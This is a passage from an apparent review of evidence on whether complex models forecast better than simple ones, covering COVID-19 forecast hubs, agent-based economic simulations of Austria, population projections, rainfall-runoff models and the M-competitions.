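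An ensemble of all eligible models had the best ratio, 0.61. The best single models were UMass-MechBayes (0.63) and Karlen-pypm (0.64), which both model transmission. But GT-DeepCOVID, a neural network, also did well at 0.75, and Cramer and colleagues found both mechanistic and mostly curve-based models near the top. Ten of the 28 models, including the baseline itself, had a ratio of 1 or more. Extra data did not guarantee accuracy, since three of the seven best single models used only counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

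Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. The baseline's error grew even faster, so 19 models beat it at four weeks but only 11 at one week. During the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

The Hub offers almost no evidence about agent-based models. *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting* classifies 74 of the Hub's models, only two of them as agent-based, and notes that both seem to have stopped after a few rounds. It suggests that the effort of calibrating so many parameters may have discouraged other teams. Teams that could not keep an agent-based model up to date don't appear in the final rankings, so the rankings don't show this practical disadvantage.

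*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) evaluated ten weeks of forecasts from October to December 2020. It included two agent-based models for Poland, which allows a small direct test of detailed models against simple ones. The table gives their weighted interval scores for weekly deaths, where lower is better.

| Forecast | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
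|---|---|---|
| MOCOS-agent1, agent-based | 147 | 272 |
| ICM-agentModel, agent-based | 672 | 1,237 |
| LANL-GrowthRate, growth-rate model | 175 | 251 |
| Median ensemble | 148 | 289 |
| Repeat of the latest count | 275 | 529 |

MOCOS-agent1 had the best score one week ahead, while ICM-agentModel did far worse than a forecast that simply repeated the latest count. Part of that difference arose because the researchers gave a model the worst score of any competitor for each week it missed. MOCOS-agent1 also beat the repeated count for cases, but its forecasts were badly overconfident, and its 95 per cent intervals for cases two weeks ahead contained the outcome only three times in nine. The researchers found no clear advantage for any type of model, and two agent-based entries over ten weeks were too little evidence to establish one.

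Statistical models may have more of an advantage in forecasting seasonal diseases than new diseases. Bracher and colleagues cite three earlier studies of influenza and dengue in which statistical models did slightly better than mechanistic ones. Forecasters of seasonal influenza can learn from many past winters, a record they lack for a new disease.

Recent evidence on influenza comes from FluSight, a forecasting contest run by the CDC. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* examines JHUAPL-DMD in the 2024–25 season. The model fits growing, shrinking and oscillating patterns to past hospital admissions. In the first five weeks of the season, it beat both a baseline that repeated the latest count and CMU-TimeSeries, historically one of the best models in the contest. JHUAPL-DMD and CMU-TimeSeries are both statistical, so the result does not show how a mechanistic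 or agent-based model would have done. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, cover three seasons of the same contest, but they compare ways of combining about 30 teams' forecasts, not types of model.

### Forecasts beyond a month

Most contests score forecasts only a few weeks ahead, which may favour models that extend recent trends. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) therefore examines forecasts of COVID-19 deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. It uses 490,210 forecasts made by 61 models from the US Hub between April 2020 and March 2021, and compares models forecasting the same place, date and horizon. The comparison excludes the agent-based models.

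They divided the compartmental models into those with and without state resetting, which adjusts the simulated numbers of infected and susceptible people to match recent data before the forecast begins. If a model fitted to a whole year implies 2,000 current infections but recent deaths imply 3,000, state resetting starts the forecast from about 3,000. Like Imperial's short fitting period, this keeps old errors out of the forecast.

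For forecasts one week ahead, repeating the latest count was more accurate on average than every type of model. From two weeks on, compartmental models with state resetting did best. Compartmental models without resetting did worse than statistical models and ensembles at short horizons, but better beyond four to five weeks. These results are averages for each type, and models of the same type varied widely. The teams chose their own methods, so the better results may partly reflect more skilled modellers.

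Other comparisons show that models of the same type can differ widely in accuracy. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that, at 12 weeks, the error was 23.7 per cent for a compartmental model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) and 98.8 per cent for Imperial's model. Statistical methods may also work at longer horizons. *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* presents a machine-learning method for forecasts up to ten weeks ahead.

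Rahmandad and colleagues then built a small model, SEIRb, to test which features improve long-range forecasts. It adds people's response to danger to an SEIR model:

β = β₀w/(1 + αf)^γ

Here β₀ is the transmission rate without any response, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the perceived risk, based on recent deaths per person. The parameters α and γ determine how strongly people respond. For example, if αf = 1 and γ = 1, transmission halves. Two more parameters set how quickly perceived risk rises and falls. With β₀ and the fatality rate, each state has six main parameters. The model leaves out age, hospital stays, travel, vaccination and new variants.

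SEIRb ranked among the ten best models at short horizons and second beyond five weeks. Without its response to risk, it did worse than the median ensemble and most individual models. State resetting helped for about eight weeks, and the weather mattered more at longer horizons. The response to risk matters because it can produce repeated waves. Rising deaths make people more cautious, which reduces infections until they relax and the next wave begins. An ordinary SEIR model with a constant transmission rate lacks this feedback.

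The best long-range models in the Hub also allowed for changes in behaviour. IHME's model assumed that states would impose restrictions once daily deaths passed eight per million people, and YYG-ParamSearch assumed that the reproduction number would eventually settle near 1. The tendency to settle near 1 may also explain why repeating the latest count works so well, since the number of infections stays roughly constant when the reproduction number is 1.

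SEIRb's success is weaker evidence than a result from a live contest. Rahmandad and colleagues gave the model only data available at each forecast date, but they designed it after the events and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. The number of forecasts also overstates the independent evidence, because the American states shared many of the same waves. With one lucky assumption, a model could correctly predict the autumn 2020 peak and score well in dozens of states.

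## Evidence from economies, populations and rivers

Epidemic forecasters usually have to estimate some of a detailed model's parameters from the case counts they want to forecast. Economists can set far more of their parameters from other data, because statistical offices record what each industry buys from the others, how many firms it contains and how much tax those firms pay. Economists can therefore build a simulation with thousands of parameters and fit very few of them to past output.

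### An agent-based model of Austria

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates Austria with one agent for each of its roughly 8.8 million residents and more than half a million firms, which span 62 industries. Each quarter, a firm plans to produce the amount its customers wanted last quarter, adjusted for the growth it expects in the whole economy. It then hires workers, buys materials and sells to customers who find it partly by chance. Adding up this activity gives gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the country's output.

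The largest group of parameters has 62 × 62 = 3,844 entries and gives the amount of each product that each industry uses. The researchers took these from Austria's input-output table, which records sales between industries. They calculated tax rates by dividing the tax collected by the income taxed, and took other values from laws and banking practice. They estimated only 16 parameters and a small covariance matrix from past time series. These describe exports, imports, government spending, the euro area's growth and inflation, and the central bank's interest rate.

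The agents' expectations also depend on past series. Each quarter, the program fits a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), to past GDP:

log(expected GDP) = a × log(last quarter's GDP) + b

If a equals 1, the agents expect GDP to grow by about b every quarter. Firms plan to produce that much more, and GDP grows by b unless they run short of workers, materials or capital. Poledna and colleagues report that a is usually close to 1. The simulation therefore tends to continue a trend described by two coefficients from the series it is forecasting, despite having millions of agents.

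The researchers calibrated the model to each of 39 quarters from early 2010 to late 2019. From each quarter, they ran it 500 times and averaged the runs to forecast up to 12 quarters ahead. They compared these forecasts with those of an AR(1) for each variable and of a DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model. Central banks commonly use DSGE models, in which households and firms plan ahead and random shocks disturb the economy. The table shows each model's root mean squared error divided by that of the AR(1), so a figure below 1 means a more accurate forecast than the AR(1)'s.

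| Variable | Agent-based, 1 quarter | Agent-based, 4 quarters | Agent-based, 12 quarters | DSGE, 1 quarter | DSGE, 4 quarters | DSGE, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Inflation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Household consumption | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Investment | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
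| Interest rate | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.48 | 3.01 | 2.80 |

The agent-based model was about as accurate as the AR(1) for everything except household consumption. Across five variables and five horizons, only one of the 25 differences between the models was significant at the 5 per cent level. The agent-based model was 1.5 per cent better for inflation four quarters ahead. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 25 independent tests.

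The test could easily have missed real differences. Even the DSGE model's 49 per cent improvement for household consumption at 12 quarters was not significant. The three-year forecasts overlap heavily, and the outcomes cover less than ten years, or about three separate three-year periods.

At 12 quarters, the agent-based model's GDP error was 49 per cent lower than that of a vector autoregression, which forecasts eight series from one another's latest values. The difference was again not significant. The vector autoregression was also a weak benchmark, with an error of 5.83 per cent compared with 2.89 per cent for the AR(1). The 49 per cent reduction implies an error of about 2.96 per cent for the agent-based model, slightly worse than the AR(1).

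The vector autoregression uses nine coefficients to forecast GDP, and the AR(1) uses two. With the 53 quarters of data used for the first forecasts, estimating these coefficients typically adds about 17 per cent to the squared one-step error of the vector autoregression and 4 per cent to that of the AR(1). A third statistical model, which also included long-run relationships among the eight series, had a lower GDP error than the agent-based model at every horizon.

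Information about the rest of the economy mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers gave both models the actual future values of exports, imports and government spending, which a real forecaster would not have had. This halved the autoregression's GDP error at 12 quarters, from 2.89 to 1.44 per cent. With the same information, the agent-based model's error was 12 per cent lower than the autoregression's, but the difference was not significant.

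The main tests also used information that was unavailable at the time, because the researchers used revised data throughout and Austria publishes its input-output tables four to five years late. They acknowledge that they were mainly testing how well the model fits the Austrian economy, and they left a test using only the data available at each date for later work.

The simulation can also forecast individual industries, but its accuracy varied widely between them. One quarter ahead, its error for construction was 24 per cent lower than that of a vector autoregression covering ten sectors. For real estate, its error was 39 per cent higher one quarter ahead and 3.7 times as high 12 quarters ahead. Poledna and colleagues suggest that the real estate figures partly reflect how national accountants estimate rents, which the model does not represent.

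### Replications in other countries

Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, rebuilt the model independently. Their forecast errors for Austria were close to the published ones, but the model did worse for Italy. One quarter ahead, its GDP error was significantly higher than that of an AR(1), by 33 to 39 per cent depending on the number of agents. Three years ahead, it was 14 to 18 per cent lower, but not significantly. The model also failed to predict Italy's downturn during the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013. It quickly settled on much the same growth path whether it started in a boom or a recession.

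Changing the number of agents made almost no difference to accuracy. For Austria, the researchers varied the number from one agent per 100,000 real ones to the full population. One quarter ahead, the GDP error was 9 per cent below the AR(1)'s with the fewest agents and 8 per cent below with the full population. Three years ahead, it was 5 per cent above the AR(1)'s with the fewest agents and 3 per cent above with the full population.

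The agents are too similar for their number to matter much. All firms in an industry have the same production coefficients, all households spend the same share of their expected income, and everyone expects the same growth and inflation. Simulating a thousand such households instead of ten reduces random variation but adds no new kind of behaviour. The Dutch epidemic model similarly gained little from its last increase in the number of agents.

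Changing the forecasting rule affected short-term accuracy more than adding millions of agents did. Di Domenico and colleagues fitted the AR(1) equations to growth rates instead of levels, both for expectations and for outside variables such as exports. A statistician could fit these few equations without a simulation. The change reduced the one-quarter GDP error by 28.7 per cent and the error for household consumption by 30.9 per cent. Forecasts two to three years ahead got worse, though not significantly.

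Two larger comparisons also found that the simulation had no general advantage over an autoregression. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of it with growth-rate equations across many EU countries from 2010 to 2019. The simulation forecast investment better than the autoregression in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression tended to forecast GDP and inflation better in many. Poledna co-wrote the paper, so this test is not independent.

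Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, ran the original model for 38 countries. The model's typical error was 3 to 12 per cent higher than an AR(1)'s for GDP and about 30 per cent lower for investment.

They then built a more detailed model, with a housing market, several banks and households that differ in income and wealth. Unlike Poledna and colleagues, they calibrated some behavioural parameters to past economic totals, using approximate Bayesian methods. The new model's GDP error was 38 to 63 per cent lower than the AR(1)'s, by far the strongest result for a detailed economic model in these comparisons.

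The result does not show that the added detail caused the improvement. Wiese and colleagues calibrated only seven parameters, chosen because they seemed to improve forecasts the most. If they chose them using the test period, the test was not fully out of sample. Three of the seven are switches that let firms use their own forecasts of growth and their own reasons for raising prices. In all 38 countries, the calibration turned all three off, which made the firms more alike.

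The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain. Wiese and colleagues scored individual simulated paths instead of the average of many paths, which favours models with smooth paths. A path that varies around the expected value can have about 1.4 times the error of a smooth forecast that contains no more information about the future, as with the long-range forecasts of the logistic map. This could explain part of the gap if the autoregression's paths were noisier than the simulation's.

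### Forecasting growth from a single table

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) describes a much smaller simulation, with about 2,000 workers and 340 firms, that takes almost all its data from an input-output table. Workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms close when their wealth falls below zero. The program runs until the simulated economy roughly reproduces the table for one year. It then runs for another 12 months, and the trend in output over those months is the growth forecast for the following year.

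Apart from the table, the model needs only the size of the workforce and a normal rate of unemployment. Jaraiz estimated none of its parameters statistically but had to choose some, such as a monthly price adjustment of 0.5 per cent and a target of keeping stocks of materials equal to two and a half months' sales. Jaraiz used the same values for every country and year.

Jaraiz forecast Austrian growth for 2011 to 2019, averaging 12 runs for each year. The mean absolute error was 1.22 percentage points over all nine years but 0.42 points in five years that Jaraiz calls normal. In those five years, seven professional forecasting institutions had an average error of 0.54 points, the same as a constant forecast of 2 per cent.

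The difference between 0.42 and 0.54 adds up to only 0.6 points over five years, and Jaraiz acknowledges that it is not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the simulation because it excludes four abnormal years, which a forecaster could not have identified in advance. The simulation predicted growth of about 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in each of those years, but the euro crisis and its aftermath held actual growth to about 1 per cent or less.

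Over all nine years, the constant forecast of 2 per cent is more accurate than the simulation. It differs from the Austrian growth figures that Jaraiz lists beside the institutions' forecasts by an average of 0.84 points. The simulation's error of 1.22 is measured against a slightly different official series, but the revisions are too small to change which forecast is more accurate.

The same method gave an average error of 1.27 points for Sweden, 3.68 for Germany and about 4.5 for France. For France, it forecast growth of 11.7 per cent in 2017 and a fall of 9.9 per cent in 2018, but the economy grew by about 2 per cent in each year. Leaving out those two years reduces the French error to 2.76 points.

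The German forecasts were too high in every year. The model had no estimated parameters, so it could not use past data to correct this bias. Even one estimated parameter would have helped. Subtracting the average of all earlier errors from each forecast for 2012 to 2019 would have cut the mean absolute error in those years from 4.1 to 1.9 points.

Jaraiz argues that the input-output table must be what makes the forecasts accurate, because two very different simulations both used one and both forecast Austria competitively. But an AR(1) and a constant were also competitive, and neither uses an input-output table. A better test would be to run the simulation with a table from the wrong year or country and measure how much its forecasts deteriorate.

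### Age structure and total population

Demographers have long debated whether detail improves forecasts of total population. Their standard approach, the cohort-component method, divides a population by age and sex. It moves each group forward in time, subtracts deaths, adds births based on the number of women of each age, and adjusts for migration. The simple alternative extends the trend in the total.

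Smith and Sincich (1992), in *Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states*, compared simple trends with more complex methods, including cohort-component projections, for the American states. They found no evidence that the complex methods forecast total population more accurately or with less bias. Rogers (1995) disputed the general claim in *Population forecasting: Do simple models outperform complex models?*

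A small example shows when age structure can help. Suppose that everybody lives to 75, nobody migrates, and the people under 25 at any date are the children of those aged 25 to 49. Each generation has been about 40 per cent larger than the one before, but from now on each person has one child on average, which is just enough to replace the parents:

| Date | Under 25 | 25 to 49 | 50 to 74 | Total |
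|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years ago | 70 | 50 | 36 | 156 |
| Today | 100 | 70 | 50 | 220 |
| In 25 years | 100 | 100 | 70 | 270 |
| In 50 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The population keeps growing for 50 years because the large young generations replace smaller old ones. Extending the total at its past percentage growth rate gives 310 after 25 years and 438 after 50, while extending it in a straight line gives 284 and 348. Both methods give forecasts that are too high because the past totals don't show that fertility has fallen.

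The age-structured model is right only because its forecaster knew that fertility would fall. If she had assumed that today's rate of 1.43 children per person would continue, she would have forecast 313 people in 25 years, almost the same number as the percentage trend gives. When birth and death rates stay constant for long enough, every age group grows at the same rate, so the age-structured model and a constant growth rate give the same total.

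Age structure therefore helps most when birth rates have recently changed, for example after a baby boom, and the forecast extends far enough ahead for the change to matter. It helps less in a state or city where migration outweighs births and deaths, because a forecaster may be unable to predict migration any better than total growth. Even if she gets fertility wrong, she will get the older groups right, because they are already alive. In the example, the forecasts of 270 and 313 both include 170 people aged 25 or over, and that number may matter more to a pension office than the total.

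However, forecasting individual age groups does not necessarily require the full method. *An evaluation of population projections by age* (Smith and Tayman, 2003) compared the full method with the simpler Hamilton-Perry method for American states and Florida counties. Hamilton-Perry needs data from only two censuses. If a county had 1,000 children aged 5 to 9 in one census and 1,100 people aged 15 to 19 ten years later, the ratio of 1.1 combines the effects of death and migration. The forecaster multiplies the current number of children aged 5 to 9 by 1.1 to project how many people will be 15 to 19 in ten years. Smith and Tayman found that the full method's forecasts were not consistently more accurate or less biased.

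### How many parameters a river record supports

River flow at a gauge is also a total, because it combines water from the whole catchment, the area that drains to that point. A detailed model can represent soil layers, slopes, plants and groundwater separately, but often the only records are of rainfall, temperature and the flow at the gauge.

Jakeman and Hornberger (1993), in *How much complexity is warranted in a rainfall-runoff model?*, asked how many parameters such records can determine. They studied seven catchments with varied landscapes and temperate climates. They first converted rainfall into effective rain, the part that eventually reaches the river, using a formula with a few parameters of its own. After that, a model with four parameters was enough to describe the response of every catchment. It divides the flow into two parts:

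quick flow today = a₁ × quick flow yesterday + b₁ × effective rain

slow flow today = a₂ × slow flow yesterday + b₂ × effective rain

If a₁ is 0.5, the quick flow halves every day after rain. If a₂ is 0.98, the slow flow takes about 34 days to halve.

The real catchment may have many underground stores that drain at different rates, but most of the differences are hard to see in their combined flow. Suppose the slow flow comes from two equal stores, one keeping 97 per cent of its flow from day to day and the other 99 per cent. A single store that keeps 98 per cent would give a total that differs from theirs by less than 1 per cent after ten dry days and by about 5 per cent after thirty. Gauge errors could easily hide such differences, and in a temperate climate it will usually rain before they grow much larger.

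In *Does a large number of parameters enhance model performance?*, Perrin, Michel and Andréassian (2001) compared 19 daily models, with three to nine fitted parameters, on 429 catchments, mostly in France. They calibrated each model on one period and verified it on another. The models with more parameters fitted the calibration period better but were no more accurate in verification. These tests used measured rainfall, so the scores do not include errors in weather forecasts.

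The error that fitting a parameter usually adds cannot explain this result by itself. Ten years of daily flows contain about 3,650 values, so if the errors were independent, nine parameters would add only about 0.25 per cent of the noise variance to the squared error. But errors in river models last for days or weeks, which leaves far fewer independent observations. The parameters can also compensate for faults in the model in ways that work in one period but not the next. If a model dries the soil too slowly, for example, calibration on wet years might hide the fault by changing how fast groundwater drains, and the forecasts would then fail in a drought.

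Perrin and colleagues blamed the structure of the complex models, which they thought was poorly suited to extracting the information in a flow record. Their results therefore don't rule out that a better-designed model could benefit from more parameters.

### Training on many catchments

More recent work has made far larger models useful by training them on many catchments at once. In *Towards learning universal, regional, and local hydrological behaviors via machine learning applied to large-sample datasets*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network on 531 American catchments. The network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), carries information forward from earlier days, much as a catchment stores water. Its inputs were the weather and fixed features of each catchment, such as its soils and slopes. It predicted flow better than conventional models, including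 those calibrated separately for each catchment.

The same group then tested the method on catchments that were not in the training data, in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins* (2019). They scored predictions by the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the observed flow

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. Across the 531 catchments, the network's median score was 0.69 without any flow data from the catchment it was predicting. A conventional model with 15 years of calibration data from each catchment scored 0.64, and the US National Water Model scored 0.58.

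Pooling helps because each new catchment adds data without adding parameters. A network of this kind has hundreds of thousands of weights. Ten years of daily flows from one catchment provide only 3,650 values, but 531 catchments provide about 1.9 million. Neighbouring rivers often rise in the same storm, so the independent evidence grows less than 531-fold, but it still grows a great deal.

Pooling records from catchments with different soils, such as sand and clay, also lets the network learn how soil affects river flow, which one catchment's record cannot show because its soil hardly changes from year to year. The network can then apply what it has learned to a new catchment whose soil has been mapped.

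A small model may not benefit from pooling. Kratzert and colleagues note that conventional models usually become much less accurate when hydrologists calibrate them for many catchments together. If a steep, rocky catchment and a flat, sandy one share the same few parameter values, the model will suit neither. A large network is flexible enough to model them differently. With one flow record, extra parameters mostly add error, but with hundreds of varied records they can reduce bias by more than they increase variance.

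*Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) shows that these networks perform best when trained on data from many catchments, so their size alone does not explain their success. The benefit also extends to real forecasts. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trained a similar system on data from thousands of gauges around the world. Its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, a leading global model's estimates for the current day.

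### Where the extra parameters got their values

Most of the Austrian simulation's parameters came from accounts and business records, so they added little of the variance that comes from fitting parameters to past GDP. But these records mainly describe the economy's size and composition. The model's expected growth still came from an autoregression, which is why its forecasts were so similar to those of an autoregression alone.

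Age counts also come from direct measurement, but they contain information about future totals because today's children will become parents. The forecast also needs birth and migration rates, which come partly from past records and partly from the demographer's judgement. An error in either rate can cancel the benefit of knowing everyone's age.

In the 19 river models, the extra parameters had to be estimated from the same flow record as the first few, and that record contained little additional information for estimating them. The neural network was also trained on flow records, but from hundreds of rivers.

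## General comparisons of simple and complex methods

Researchers have made only a handful of comparisons between simple and complex methods for each of epidemics, economies, populations and rivers, so some have pooled results across fields. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. None of the 32 papers found complex methods more accurate on balance, and in the 25 papers that gave numerical results, complex methods had 27 per cent more error than simple ones on average.

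Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works, what prior knowledge it contains, how its parts fit together and how its forecasts bear on a decision. They deliberately ignore the number of variables, so a model of American presidential elections that adds up 27 variables with equal weights counts as simple. Its error was 48 per cent lower than that of a typical regression model of the same elections. Bayesian methods count as complex even when they have few parameters, and so does an autoregression in one of the contests Green and Armstrong cite, although economists and epidemiologists often use autoregressions as their simple benchmark.

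The 27 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how much extra parameters increase forecast error. The election model has many variables but hardly any weights to estimate, so the break-even rule would predict its success.

To find studies, Green and Armstrong searched the internet, followed references and wrote to researchers, asking especially for cases in which complexity had helped. This was a fair way to look for contrary evidence. But they included few of the studies that readers proposed, typically because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables. The studies excluded for this reason may have been the most relevant to a forecaster deciding how many parameters to include. Green and Armstrong also rated the methods themselves instead of asking users, and they describe their assessments as crude and their search as incomplete.

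The comparisons also favour simplicity by counting ties for the simple method. A tie is reasonable evidence that complexity doesn't help, but not that it does harm. Some of the error figures compare one or two simple methods with the average error of many complex ones. A few very bad complex methods can raise that average, so it reflects the risk of choosing a complex method at random, not the error of the best one.

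Hardly any of the studies Green and Armstrong describe involve a model that simulates how a system's parts behave. The closest are population models and economic models with several interacting equations. The economic models did not improve accuracy in any of five comparisons. For population models, a 1997 review by the demographer Stanley Smith found six studies in which complexity did not improve accuracy and one in which it did. In Green and Armstrong's main example of simulation, which they class as simple, people act out the roles of the parties to a conflict without using equations.

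### Two counterexamples

In the same journal issue, Armstrong, Green and Andreas Graefe proposed a "golden rule" of forecasting, which is to be conservative. Their advice included shrinking trends and estimated weights. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accepted this advice for the average situation but gave two cases in which it failed.

Their first case uses 998 monthly series from M3, the third in a line of forecasting contests that began with the M-competition. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts the next value with one parameter, α:

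new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest value − old forecast)

A damped-trend method extends the recent trend but shrinks it at each further step. ARIMA models forecast a series from its own past values and past errors. The table shows each method's error relative to a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change, so lower is better. A series counts as stable if the methods' ranking changed little during an earlier test period.

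| Method | All 998 series | 249 stable series | 390 non-seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | 1.06 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| Damped trend | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| ARIMA | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.02 |

Fildes and Petropoulos emphasise that ARIMA was about a third more accurate than simple smoothing on the stable series. Most of that gap is probably due to seasonality, because they seem to have applied simple smoothing without seasonal adjustment, and simple smoothing was the best of the three methods on non-seasonal series. ARIMA was 7 per cent more accurate than the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast on the stable series.

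In their second case, they predicted the monthly price of petrol from four variables, including the price of crude oil, and compared an ordinary regression with a model that weights all four equally. With 24 months of data, the equal-weights model was 1 per cent more accurate than the regression up to six months ahead and 6 per cent less accurate after that. With 60 months, it was 11 per cent less accurate up to six months ahead and 23 per cent less accurate after that. One price tested over two years is weak evidence, but the regression's improvement with more data is consistent with the break-even rule, since a longer record allows four coefficients to be estimated more precisely.

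### The Makridakis competitions

The statistician Spyros Makridakis began organising forecasting contests when many economists expected large models to win. *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity* (Makridakis, 1995) reports that some weather and economic models of the 1960s had as many as 50,000 equations, and that later studies found no difference in accuracy between small and large economic models.

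The first M-competition, in 1982, covered 1,001 series. According to Green and Armstrong, simple exponential smoothing and a forecast of no change, both seasonally adjusted, were at least as accurate as all 16 more complex methods, and their percentage error was 34 per cent lower than the complex methods' average. The gap was 27 per cent in the second competition but only about 1 per cent in the third. Green and Armstrong suggest that by then contestants had learned from the earlier results and stopped entering the complex methods that failed badly.

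Makridakis blames changing conditions for the failures. Estimation variance would make a flexible method inaccurate even if the future resembled the past, but patterns in business and economic series often change after the model has been fitted. He reports that the correlation between a model's fit to past data and its forecast accuracy was only about 0.2 for the first three steps ahead and close to zero by the twelfth. In one study, 17 per cent of outcomes fell outside the 95 per cent intervals at one step ahead and 26 per cent at six.

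M4, held in 2018, used 100,000 series from business, economics, demography and other areas. Pure machine-learning methods did worse than standard statistical ones, but a hybrid of the two won. *The M4 Competition* reports that the hybrid was close to 10 per cent more accurate than a benchmark that averaged several methods.

Its designer, Slawek Smyl, explains in Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018), *M4 Forecasting Competition*, that a neural network usually has too many weights to fit to a single series. However, the forecasts of one network trained on all the series tend to be too alike. Smyl's program therefore estimates a few smoothing coefficients for each series and uses them to track its level and seasonal pattern. It divides the data by both, which puts all the series on a common scale. One network, with weights shared by all the series, then forecasts what remains after this division.

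Sharing parameters across series reduces the variance they add to each forecast, which makes the break-even rule easier to meet. Ten extra parameters that add 50 to a forecast's variance when fitted to one series add only 0.05 when 1,000 independent series of the same length share them. Pooled models of river flow work for the same reason. Sharing also biases forecasts for any series that behaves differently from the others, and Smyl's separate smoothing coefficients for each series reduce that bias.

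### Machine learning wins M5

M5, in 2020, was the first of these contests in which pure machine-learning methods took all the top places. Teams forecast 28 days of sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store at Walmart, and the organisers scored both these forecasts and their sums, up to the company's total. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) reports that the winner's error was 22.4 per cent lower than that of the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the results.

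Only 7.5 per cent of the 5,507 teams beat exponential smoothing, while 48.4 per cent beat a forecast of no change and 35.8 per cent beat a seasonal version of that forecast. Part of the problem was how teams chose among their own forecasts, since 12.2 per cent had submitted one that beat exponential smoothing at some point in the contest.

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, treats the 7.5 per cent as a rough prior probability of beating the benchmark. He acknowledges that some teams may have lost interest after one attempt, and that Walmart's steady prices make its sales unusually easy to forecast with exponential smoothing. He found that the winner beat the benchmark on only 58.5 per cent of the series. The contest gave more weight to products with high sales revenue, and the winner did best on those and on the larger totals.

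Essentially all of the top 50 teams trained their models on many series at once. The winner used LightGBM, a program that builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. He trained 220 models on groups of products and forecast each series by averaging the predictions of six of them with equal weights.

The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40 per cent for the company's total sales, but by only 3 per cent for individual products. This is weak evidence that complex methods are especially good at forecasting totals, because the total is a single series, tested over a single 28-day period, and the team with the best forecast of it came only 28th overall. The teams also had thousands of product histories, along with prices and a calendar of events. Adding promotions and special events to one exponential smoothing method cut its error for the total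 by 25.5 per cent and left its product forecasts almost unchanged. Some of the gain for the total therefore came from information about causes that cannot be found in past totals.

### Pretrained models on short series

A forecaster with only one series can still benefit from others by using a network already trained on them, such as TimesFM-3. Ebrahim and colleagues found TimesFM-3 robust at short horizons on simulated series. They also tested several pretrained models on 1,000 monthly series from M4, giving each method either the last 24, 48 or 96 months or the full history. A score of 1 means the forecast error equals the average error, over the past data, of repeating the previous year's value.

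| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex, pretrained | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3, pretrained | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-Bolt, pretrained | 1.158 | 1.023 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |

With 24 months of history, TiRex and TimesFM-3 had about 5 or 6 per cent less error than the classical average, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance. With 48 months, the two models had no advantage. Four of the M4 entries from 2018 were more accurate than every pretrained model when all used the full history.

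Pretrained models also differ widely in reliability. On the simulated series, TimesFM-3's error was never far above that of the best method. The other four pretrained models' worst errors were between 2.18 and 3.06 times the best method's, no better as a group than automatic ARIMA's 2.22.

Ebrahim and colleagues gave an ARIMA program the terms of the true process, so that it had only to estimate their coefficients. It beat the pretrained model TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 cases. When the program had to choose the terms from 24 observations, its error rose by 10 to 14 per cent on three of the processes. A small model with the correct structure can therefore do very well on a short series, but forecasters rarely know the structure for certain.

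Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured how much training data classical methods need to match pretrained models. They compared six pretrained models with four classical ones on 30 datasets. On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model outperformed the classical methods however much data they had. On six, a classical method matched it using 5 per cent of the training data or less, and on the other eight, a classical method needed at least 20 per cent.

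Ten of the datasets were seasonal and had fewer than 700 training points. With less than a fifth of those points, the classical methods lost on four of the ten datasets and could not be fitted to the other six. Adjusting the pretrained networks to the new series rarely helped, and on short series it increased the error by up to 52 per cent.

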